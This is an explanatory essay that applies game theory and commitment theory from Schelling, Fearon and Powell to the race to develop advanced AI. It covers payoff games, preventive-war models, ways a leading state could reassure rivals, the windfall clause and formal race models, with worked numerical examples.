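# Credible Commitments and the Race to Develop Advanced AI

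## What a commitment is and who would have to make one

In the study of strategy, a commitment is a promise or threat about future conduct that one party makes to influence what another does now. It is credible when others have reason to expect that the party will carry it out. Economists and scholars of war worked out these ideas in the twentieth century, and researchers now apply them to the development of advanced AI.

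The companies and state programmes that build the most capable AI systems ("developers") often say that they would slow down or take more care if their rivals did the same. In September 2026 the heads of three American rivals, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, said within days of one another that AI development needs to slow. In theory, any of them could have slowed its own work at once. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), rivalry at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Donald Trump were obstacles to a joint effort.

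Developers in this position may face a commitment problem, in which all of them would gain from an agreement but at least one would later benefit from breaking it, so they never make it or fail to keep it. The likely result is racing, which means developing faster or less carefully than they would without rivals. Restraint means developing more slowly or more carefully than they would if competition alone set their pace and level of care.

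### The parties and what they race for

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The Chinese developer best known abroad is DeepSeek, whose R1 and V3 models topped app-store charts in both countries in early 2025 (Qi, *DeepSeek*, 2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has ranked China second only to the United States in AI and called it the country most likely to overtake the US (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

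The US and Chinese governments are also parties, and it is hard to separate them from the companies. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the US government already buys AI from private firms for military use. They also cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the success of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. A promise from Washington that left the companies free would therefore do little to reassure Beijing, and a promise from the companies would not bind Washington.

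Being first brings a company customers and capital. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a sceptical commentary on the industry's offers to regulate itself, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of firms in an outright race for market share and investors' money. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026.

A state stands to gain security from winning the race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) lay out this argument in order to attack it. The argument is that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and no state could tolerate a rival having one. In their example, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build and a 20% chance that China builds one if they abstain.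 If the officials consider the two outcomes equally ruinous, they build. Patell and Guest doubt that AI can provide such a decisive advantage, but the fear of one may be enough to drive a rival to extreme measures.

Rushing an AI system makes it less safe because testing takes staff and computing time that could otherwise go into finishing it sooner. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how one company's decision to trim safety work for speed lowers its rivals' expected places in the race, which gives them a reason to trim too. This can continue until winning is barely worthwhile. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but the paper attributes their better record to regulation, liability and customers, which make them pay for more of the harm they cause.

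In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if developers spent that time on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend).

### Commitments, intentions and forecasts

Few of the statements developers make about the future are commitments. A forecast tells others what the speaker expects to happen. A statement of intent reports what the speaker currently plans, and the speaker can change those plans without breaking their word. Amodei's September essay contains all three. The warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months is a forecast. If nothing of the kind occurs, Amodei will have been mistaken but will not have broken a promise. The declaration that developers must slow the pace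 of improvement is at most a statement of intent, since it names no rate or date that later conduct could contradict. Anthropic's undertaking to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access is a commitment, because it specifies an act and outsiders can find out whether the act took place.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) expresses the belief that safe AI is possible and assures readers that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This has the form of a promise but little of the substance, because the trigger is a belief inside Anthropic and rivals could not tell whether it had changed.

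International relations scholars use "cheap talk" to mean statements a speaker can make without giving anything up. Patell and Guest grant that years of consistent cheap talk can shift a rival's beliefs a little. But a developer that meant to hold back and one that meant to race in secret would both find it convenient to promise restraint. Game theory has a stricter test, under which a commitment is credible if keeping it will be the rational choice when the time comes to decide, whatever the speaker feels today.

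Passing that test usually takes verification and enforcement. Verification means checking whether a party is doing what it promised, and enforcement means penalizing a party caught breaking its promise. The economist Thomas Schelling recognized the importance of verification. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, noted that if a country agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", nobody can measure whether it complied. The parties may have to base their bargain on something visible that stands in for what they want, as an employer pays a salesman by sales and not by effort. As with the promise about exports, nobody can measure whether a party has kept a promise to develop AI "responsibly".

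### Why giving up an option can help

Schelling's best-known claim is that a bargainer's hold over an opponent can come from "the power to bind oneself". The essay's example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "sixteen is my limit" achieves little, because the seller knows better. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 on paying any more than $16,000. At a price of $19,000 the buyer would now gain $1,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. The seller can see this, and must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has become stronger by making one choice ruinous. (The seller does have a counter-move, which is to find the third party and pay for the buyer's release.)

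A promise of restraint uses the same logic for a friendlier purpose. Schelling observes that the law grants corporations the privilege of being sued, which nobody seems to want. Without it they could hardly borrow or sign contracts, since lenders would have no hold over them. A kidnapper may want to free a hostage who would gladly promise silence, but they may find no deal because the hostage cannot make the promise binding. Developers that sincerely want a slower race can likewise be unable to bind themselves to a promise of restraint.

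A commitment device is anything that makes a promise binding when it otherwise would not be. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies such devices for future AI systems that bargain with each other. Companies and states have no close counterpart to one group of these devices, in which AI systems inspect each other's internal workings, but much of the rest also applies to them.

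A party can make a commitment by removing its own option to break it. Leskelä's examples include firms that invest in assets they cannot put to another use, and Soviet control systems, presumably built so that sensors alone could trigger nuclear retaliation. Schelling's example is two countries that want to keep an island out of military use and may have to destroy its usefulness to do so. An AI counterpart would be chips built to block certain kinds of work, though Patell and Guest cite an estimate that such hardware could take several years to develop. Devices like these are rigid, and Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as odd weather have brought nuclear forces close to launching by mistake.

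It can put up a deposit that it loses if it breaks its commitment, as the house buyer did. Patell and Guest discuss an escrow in which the United States would hand over assets, lose them if it used AI to threaten another country's survival, and recover them if it kept its word. The difficulty is that the deposit must be worth more than whatever the state would gain by breaking the commitment, and a sum that looks enormous now might look small to a state that AI had made vastly richer.

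An easier way to commit is to stake a reputation. A union that negotiates with many employers can hold firm against one of them because the others are watching. Schelling adds that this works only if both the pledge and the outcome are public. Leskelä sees a further weakness where stakes rise over time, as they do in AI. A party planning one large betrayal has reason to behave well until then, so a clean record is weak evidence of how it will act when the decision matters most.

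Finally, a party can delegate to someone with different incentives. For example, an agent cannot concede more than $16,000 if that is all the board has authorised and the board cannot meet again for months. Leskelä describes a manager whose job is to keep a firm in its market regardless of profits, so a rival cannot scare the manager off with a price war. The appointment must itself be hard to reverse, or the rival will respond to the principal's incentives instead of the agent's. Anthropic's outside evaluators are only partly an example of delegation, because they check and report but the company decides whether to continue.

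Leskelä concludes that promises to cooperate may be easier to make credible than threats, because the recipient of a promise wants to see proof and will help check it, while the target of a threat would rather not listen.

### Two games with numbers

How much credibility a promise needs depends on what each side could gain by breaking it. Two standard games illustrate this. In each, two developers choose at the same time whether to show restraint or race, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

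| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |
| One races alone: the racer gets | 4 | 2 |
| One races alone: the restrainer gets | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, so racing is one point better however much the developer trusts its rival. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had restrained.

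A penalty can close that gap. Let *d* be the chance that others detect a breach and *F* the payoff the developer then loses. Against a restrained rival, racing yields 4 − *dF* and restraint yields 3, so restraint is at least as good only if *dF* is at least 1. If detection is certain, a penalty of 1 is enough. At a 50% chance of detection the penalty must be 2, and at 10% it must be 10, more than three times what either side gets from mutual restraint. If inspection is weak, the necessary penalty may be more than a developer can bear or a rival is willing to impose.

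The assurance game, also called the stag hunt or trust dilemma, changes only the lone racer's payoff, to 2, perhaps because the system it rushes out also endangers its owner. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, and racing is still the best reply to racing. If the other side restrains with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 3*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half.

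That threshold depends on the payoffs. In a version from Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), two friendly players get 50 each, two aggressive players get 20 each, and a lone aggressor gets 40 while its victim gets nothing. Being friendly is then the better choice only if the other player is more than two thirds likely to be friendly. Katzke and Futerman value mutual restraint at 10, mutual racing at 1, racing alone at 2 and restraint alone at 0 (reading their matrix as their definition requires), which lowers the threshold to one ninth. They infer that inspection of a superintelligence treaty could work even if it were far from perfect. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on whether 10 is a reasonable value for mutual restraint.

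In an assurance game, verification can reassure developers without any change in the payoffs, because each side wants to hold back once it sees the other doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer prefers to race even when it knows for certain that its rival is holding back, so verification has to come with a penalty for racing.

Repetition can supply part of that penalty. Schelling imagines two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did, but who fear being cheated. If they split the gift into many small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time. Developers could likewise restrain themselves in steps, and end their restraint at the first breach. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* agrees that repeated dilemmas are generally easier to solve, but warns that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game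 the parties play only once.

Researchers disagree about which game-theory model describes AI development. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma model to advocates of racing and rejects it, arguing that racing is not in a developer's own interest. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence, assuming that states understand the dangers.

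Developers have a commitment problem only if they want a safety agreement, and some may not. In the experimental game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always cut corners finish with 68 points each if nothing goes wrong, and two who always play safe get 59 each. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome only when the risk of disaster from constant corner-cutting exceeds about 13%. Developers who put the danger below such a level would not want the agreement.

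Much therefore depends on each side's beliefs about danger and about what the other side believes. A developer whose own payoffs are those of the assurance game will still race if it thinks its rival expects a payoff of 4 from racing alone, because it will then put the chance of the rival's restraint well below one half. It will do so even if it has misjudged the rival completely. Inspectors can show such a developer what its rival is doing today, but not what the rival wants. An adequate penalty helps because it gives the rival a reason to show restraint even if the developer's suspicion is correct.

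## Why rivals cannot simply promise restraint

A penalty deters only if someone can impose it. Courts can fine a company that breaks a contract, but no court has that power over the strongest states. Theorists of war conclude from this that two governments may be unable to find a deal that either could trust, even if they know each other's strength and aims exactly and both want to avoid a war. Their reasoning also explains much about the rivalry in AI.

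### The deal that fighting wastes

War harms both sides, so both would gain by agreeing on its likely outcome in advance instead of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states sometimes fail to do this. In the article's example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. They can instead fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31.

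More generally, suppose one side would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would inflict losses of *a* on that side and *b* on its opponent, as fractions of the prize. Both sides then prefer peace if it gives the first side a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This range has width *a* + *b*, the total losses from the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

This result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's survival and that the parties can divide the prize. Some prizes look indivisible, and being first to build superintelligence may be one of them. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that a deal still exists when the prize is indivisible. Two states that want the same territory could draw lots, with odds that match their chances of winning a war, and both would be better off on average because they would avoid the destruction.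 Two AI powers could in principle draw lots for the right to go first, but the loser would have no reason to honour the result.

Secrecy is one reason states miss the deals available to them. If both players in the $100 example are certain they would win, each values fighting at $80 and no split can satisfy them. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, and the truth may be too valuable to reveal. Before their war of 1904, Japan knew much more than Russia about how the two armies compared. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about this, and explaining them would have spoiled Japan's plan of attack. AI developers have a similar difficulty, because the best evidence of their progress might also help a rival catch up.

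Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. Each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone. Schelling's donors to the Red Cross could protect themselves by giving in instalments, but Fearon points out that repetition does not help the gunslingers, because the cheated one may not be alive for the next round.

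### Why a rising power cannot buy peace

The commitment problem is most severe when one side is growing stronger. Fearon argues that a declining state may attack a rising one even if it does not expect a later invasion, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival is stronger. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Even without attacking anyone, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. Russia might have wanted to promise moderation, but everyone could see that nobody could enforce the promise. Fearon does not think this fear alone caused the First World War, but he thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk war.

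Concessions can create the same difficulty. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both wanted to avoid.

Powell derives a single condition that covers these cases, along with coups and civil wars. Two parties share a stream of benefits, and either can use force to secure a share of everything still to come, though this destroys part of it. Let *B* be the value of everything they have to divide. Let *R* and *D* be what the rising and declining parties could each secure by fighting now, and *R*′ what the rising party could secure by fighting in the next period, discounted to its present value. Bargaining breaks down if

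*R*′ − *R* > *B* − (*R* + *D*)

Peace can break down when the rising party's gain in strength over one period is larger than what the two parties save by not fighting. This happens because a rising party can credibly offer only what it will have no reason to take back later. If its strength grows quickly, that may be too little to persuade a rival that is still strong today not to fight.

### A worked example

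Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period settles both divisions. The declining state would win a war in the first period with probability 0.9, but its chance falls to 0.3 in the second. A war in either period reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

The declining state can expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 from fighting at once. The rising state can try to prevent this by handing over the entire first prize, which is worth 1. But it could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war in the second period, so nobody would believe its promise to keep less than 0.6 of the second prize. The declining state can therefore count on at most 0.4 of that prize. It attacks because peace is worth at most 1.4 to it, less than the 1.7 it expects from war.

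| | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Peace without a binding promise | at most 1.4 | at least 0.6 |
| Binding promise of 0.86 per period to the declining state | 1.72 | 0.28 |

If the rising state could bind itself to give the declining state 0.86 in each period, both would do better than in a war. Any figure between 0.85 and 0.95 would also work. But in the second period, the rising state would be keeping 0.14 when it could get 0.6 by fighting, so it would demand new terms. The declining state foresees this. The rising state loses more than the declining state from its own inability to commit, because war leaves it with 0.1 and a binding promise would have left it with 0.28 over the two periods.

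In Powell's terms, the rising state's strength grows from 0.1 to 0.6, a gain of 0.5, while peace saves only the two sides' combined war costs of 0.2. Peace could survive without a binding promise if the declining state's later chance of winning were at least 0.6, or if war cost each side at least 0.25.

The example assumes that both states know the odds and costs of war, care only about average results, and value the second period as much as the first. They can divide the prize in any proportion, the winner of a war takes all of it, and no outsider can enforce a deal. The shift in power is certain and sudden, and the rising state cannot slow it.

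Fearon notes that a rising state may have good reason to limit its own growth or hand some of its new strength to its rival. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours make compensating gains, which reduced the neighbours' reason to attack. In AI, a leader could share chips or models, or slow down so that the balance of power never shifted much in any one period. If the shift is gradual enough, the parties may not need a binding promise.

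Promises of restraint can fail even between parties of good character. In Fearon's and Powell's models, the parties understand each other's motives, and those motives never change. A rising state may be sincere in the first period and still have reason to demand more in the second, when it is stronger.

### Two promises about AI

A developer can promise to keep to an agreed pace or level of care while building its systems. It can also promise that if it ends up with the strongest AI, it will not use it to dominate or ruin the others. Each promise can partly replace the other, because developers that were sure to stay level would have little need for assurances about what a winner would do, and a developer that expected to be treated well after losing would have less reason to hurry.

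Powell's condition applies to any wasteful way of securing a share before the odds get worse. Racing is one, because it wastes part of the prize by raising the chance of a disaster, as war does through destruction. A developer that expects to fall behind may still prefer racing to relying on a rival's generosity. Racing also harms the party that starts it much less than war does, and the less a party loses by grabbing a share, the smaller the shift in power that can wreck a deal. The commitment problem should therefore lead to racing long before it leads to war.

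Rivals who promise not to race ahead must keep that promise every day, while they are still close in strength. If one cheats and another notices, the second can resume its own work and so impose part of the penalty itself. This gives little protection if a short head start is enough to win. Fearon compares a state's chance of winning a war if it strikes first with its chance if its opponent does. If the gap is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war, no peaceful division is stable, because one side will always gain by striking. The same would be true of AI if a few weeks of secret work could settle the contest. However, Fearon doubts that this happens often in war. Leaders in July 1914 believed that striking first gave a large advantage, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years.

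Keeping pace with a rival indefinitely may also be expensive. Powell describes states that go to war because trying to remove a threat would cost less than arming against it year after year. President Eisenhower appears to have considered such a war in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. An agreement that left both sides paying to race at equal speed forever would have a similar weakness.

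A promise not to exploit a lead has to be kept only after one party has won, when the others may have lost any means of punishing it for breaking the promise. The winner would then be in the same position as the rising state in the second period of the example, which is why this promise is the harder of the two to make credible.

### How a leading state could reassure the others

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean not exploiting a lead. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They aim to make a frightened rival less likely to start a preventive war.

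A promise of restraint by the United States faces two difficulties. The "power shift problem" is that a rival may learn little from how the United States behaves now, or from the costs it faces now, about how it would act once AI had made it vastly more powerful. The "type shift problem" is that intentions change. A new president may have different goals, and so may the same president once dominance is within reach.

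A formal model shows why costly signals of restraint fail. A leading state sends a signal, and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains overwhelming power and decides whether to use it. Suppose that domination is worth 10 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a peaceful one, and that either would lose 3 in a preventive war. A peaceful leader would accept a loss of up to 3 to send a signal that averted the war. An aggressive leader would accept a loss of up to 13, because it would also gain the chance to dominate. It can match any signal that a peaceful leader would send, so the rival learns nothing from seeing one. Other numbers give the same result, as long as the aggressive leader gains something from domination.

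A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its promise works better. In this example, a penalty of 10 or more would make even an aggressive leader keep its word. But it is unclear who would impose it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained by it. Foreign governments normally punish one another in later dealings, but a dominant United States might no longer care about those. Patell and Guest expect that breaking the promise would still do some damage to the leader's reputation, but probably too little to make the promise credible.

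Congress could also enforce restraint, and it would keep its legal powers even if a foreign rival became weak. Patell and Guest suggest laws that would require the president to consult Congress before using force and would tighten the rules on covert action, which sometimes let a president tell only eight members of Congress about an operation. Such laws would make it harder for one person to exploit a lead on impulse. They would reassure a rival less if Congress itself favoured exploiting the lead, since Congress can repeal its own laws.

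The United States could also try to make exploitation impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. But developers do not yet know how to make refusals reliable. A rival would also need to know that there were no secret systems, that nobody had retrained the systems it had inspected, and that those systems would not help build successors with weaker restrictions. Even then, AI that did only peaceful research might produce inventions with military uses. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would have to determine who attacked first, and each side would have reason to look for ways to fool it. A weapon that shuts down outside a permitted area only has to detect its location, which is much easier.

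Escrow has another problem when the leader expects its deposit back, because the leader can wait for repayment and then attack. Patell and Guest propose permanently keeping a large number of American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American developers could use the chips remotely, and the host could enforce the deal by seizing or destroying them if Washington broke its promise. A dominant United States might be able to retake the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host at the same time as its intended victim, which is harder than striking the victim alone.

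The punishment could also be automatic, as in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest imagine a similar trigger that would cut the power to important military data centres if the United States launched a first strike. A false alarm could be disastrous, but an override might let the leader escape the punishment.

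The paper concludes that no single measure is likely to be enough. In its view, if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to abuse that advantage, a credible promise of restraint would take great political effort as well as technical breakthroughs.

### Sharing the winnings

Developers could also make losing less frightening by agreeing in advance that the winner will share its gains. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) proposes a contract under which an AI company would give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. Under its indicative terms, the company would owe a growing share of any profits above 1% of the world's economic output, now more than $1 trillion a year, up to half of each additional dollar. The paper urges companies to sign early, while such profits still look unlikely and the promise costs little,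 because a company that expected such profits would be much less willing to sign.

The clause could make a race safer if everyone expected the winner to pay. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models firms that can win sooner by neglecting safety. The leading firm is ahead of the runner-up in capability by Δ. Each firm has a level of "enmity", *e*, which ranges from 0 if it would not mind a rival's victory to 1 if it thinks that would be as bad as a disaster. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.9, that chance is one in three. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well, which they rate at 0.2 on the enmity scale, the formula for the clause reduces their effective enmity to 0.5, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 60%.

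Bova and colleagues also find that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are, and they count this as evidence that the pledges are credible. But this finding concerns firms that have not yet won. The model assumes that the winner pays, when a firm that already has the money would still have to decide whether to pay what it pledged.

O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company that owed money under the clause would be among the most powerful actors in the world. It might find loopholes, or bribe or threaten the officials responsible for enforcing the contract. They suggest choosing a jurisdiction with reliable courts and giving the recipients a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. These measures would help against a very rich defendant, but only if courts still had the power to make it pay.

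A company might defeat the clause through ordinary litigation. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English contract law, considers a company that owes 10% of its profits above some level. The company can pay, or it can break the contract and risk a court ordering it to pay at most the same amount, plus legal fees. Breaking the contract will usually be cheaper. If the company expected a 50% chance of losing in court, the award would have to be about twice the original debt to make paying the better choice. English courts will not enforce a term that punishes a breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest, so it may be impossible to write such a penalty into the contract.

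The company might also sell its technology to a buyer that had never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so the shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the company. According to the legal analysis, however, a court might treat the lost profits as too speculative to compensate if the sale came before the windfall, and it would not undo a sale to a buyer who had acted in good faith. The analysis recommends basing the clause on shares, because English courts are more willing to order a company to deliver something unique than to enforce a promise of money.

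Several proposals in 2026 also relied on shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to an American sovereign fund, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares to a public fund (Fortune, 2026).

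Once a company has transferred its shares, nobody has to rely on its promise to give them away. The new owner could defend its property in court, and under the Sanders bill the government would have claimed the shares by law. This improves on a promise of future profits, but it still depends on an American government that is able and willing to protect the fund from the company, and a later Congress could change the terms.

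Sharing profits also does little to redistribute or limit power. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause would leave control of advanced AI in private hands, and any shares transferred under it would be non-voting. A fund for the American public does not protect China against an American lead. In the worked example, the rising state needed to hand over some of its future strength or bind itself not to use it. Sharing its income would have helped only while it chose to keep paying.

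### Whether AI fits the theory

The theory does not require a lead in AI to be decisive. In the example, the declining state attacks even though it would still have a 30% chance of winning in the second period. A lead may not be decisive in practice, because other states could retaliate. Patell and Guest cite research which finds that even sole possession of powerful AI would probably not let a state dominate the others, since it would have to bring the expected harm from their retaliation below a disastrous level. Retaliation matters more to the theory because it makes war more damaging. In the example, peace could survive once each side stood to lose 0.25 from war, and each would lose far more than that in a nuclear war. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect a preventive war between nuclear powers, and more reason to expect less damaging responses, such as racing or sabotage.

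A lead may also be temporary. Patell and Guest find this reassuring, because a promise would then have to last only until the others caught up. This is right if the leader cannot do anything permanent in the meantime. If it can, a temporary lead may be more dangerous than a lasting one. Suppose the example had a third period, in which the first state's chance of winning returned to 0.9. In the second period, the temporary leader could expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 from fighting for both remaining prizes. Peace could give it all of the second prize but only 0.2 of the third, because its rival could by then secure 0.8 by fighting. The leader would therefore get at most 1.2 from peace, so it would attack in the second period.

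Patell and Guest argue that the purpose of reassuring an adversary is to protect the United States from a war that would be very damaging even if it won. This is their answer to the objection, which some people will raise, that reassurance is a concession the United States should not make. They add that during the Cold War the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

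Finally, governments may not think about AI in this way. Fearon's argument concerns rational states that each act as a single person would, and he acknowledges that real leaders may not behave like this. Rational leaders would often lower their estimate of their own chances in a war when a rival stood firm in a crisis, but Fearon knows of no clear case in which leaders did so.

Patell and Guest draw some hope from uncertainty, since a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would abuse it. In the original example, suppose the declining state is unsure whether its chance of winning will fall to 0.3 or stay at 0.9. If the fall has probability *q*, peace can be worth up to 2 − 0.6*q* to that state, against 1.7 for war, so it has reason to attack only if it thinks the fall is more likely than not. Reassurance therefore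 only has to bring a rival's fear below a threshold of this kind.

By the same calculation, reassurance could backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret weapons programmes might suggest that AI has brought new weapons within reach. A rival might then trust American intentions a little more but think the shift in power much more likely, and end up closer to attacking.

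## How race models change when promises can bind

In the bargaining models, the danger comes from fighting, whereas in models of technology races, each developer chooses how much danger to create while it tries to finish first. The simplest race models leave out promises, so they serve as a baseline for judging what a promise adds.

### Races without promises

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity, as in Bova and colleagues' model of the windfall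 clause. The teams choose once and cannot make agreements.

The teams' safety levels depend on what they know about capabilities. If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*). If each knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. If every capability is public, the leader chooses Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. Safety is capped at 1 in each case. For two teams, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

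| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *µ* = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *µ* = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest here, because a team that knows nothing about its position has less reason to gamble than one that knows it is weak. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on *µ* and on the enmity between the teams. When capabilities are private, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, so both teams must be weak. When capabilities are public, the winner takes large risks if the two teams are close. If *µ* is large, the teams are less likely to both be weak than to be close, so private knowledge is safer. With less enmity, a smaller lead is enough to make the leader careful, and public knowledge can then be safer.

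The highest score wins for certain in this model, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax it for a race between two states. A state whose capability minus safety is *k* beats a rival with *k*′ with probability

exp(*mk*) / (exp(*mk*) + exp(*mk*′))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that gives up a fifth of full safety moves 0.2 ahead of an otherwise equal rival. This raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55% if *m* is 1, to 77% if *m* is 6, and to 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

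Cutting corners helps a developer little when luck matters a lot, so decisive races are usually more dangerous. In the main simulation, which sets enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high values of *m* with well-understood fields and the last stages of a race. AI would have a high *m* if more computing power reliably produced better systems.

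Some models also cover races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both states then invest less in safety, because part of the benefit of each state's caution goes to its rival. This describes AI more closely, since several developers run powerful systems at once.

### When the threat of a new race enforces a promise

A promise can hold without a court if breaking it would start a race that the cheat would rather avoid. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* < 1. Only once either firm's capability exceeds the threshold can a disaster occur, at any time, and end both firms' profits for good. Until a disaster occurs, a firm's profit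 grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

The firms can race, or they can pace themselves. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, which here means advancing at speed *g*. The choice depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as costly as it really is:

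- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between that figure and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are equilibria.
- If it is higher still, pacing remains an equilibrium, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed does not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety work advanced at 0.9 instead, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger, partly because a firm gives up less growth while waiting for it.

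In the middle range, the firms are playing something close to an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. It would earn 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races, although both firms would prefer to pace together.

Each firm must also be able to see what the other is doing. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a rival notices any progress. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.75 above the threshold, pacing is worth 0.40. Breaking away is worth 0.36 if the rival notices immediately, but 0.42 if it notices after half a unit of time, because the firm that broke away has built a lead by then. Pacing is sustainable here only if the delay is below about 0.27 units. (The units are arbitrary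 and can't be converted to months.) If the hazard is high enough, pacing can be sustained with any delay, but at low hazards it fails however short the delay is.

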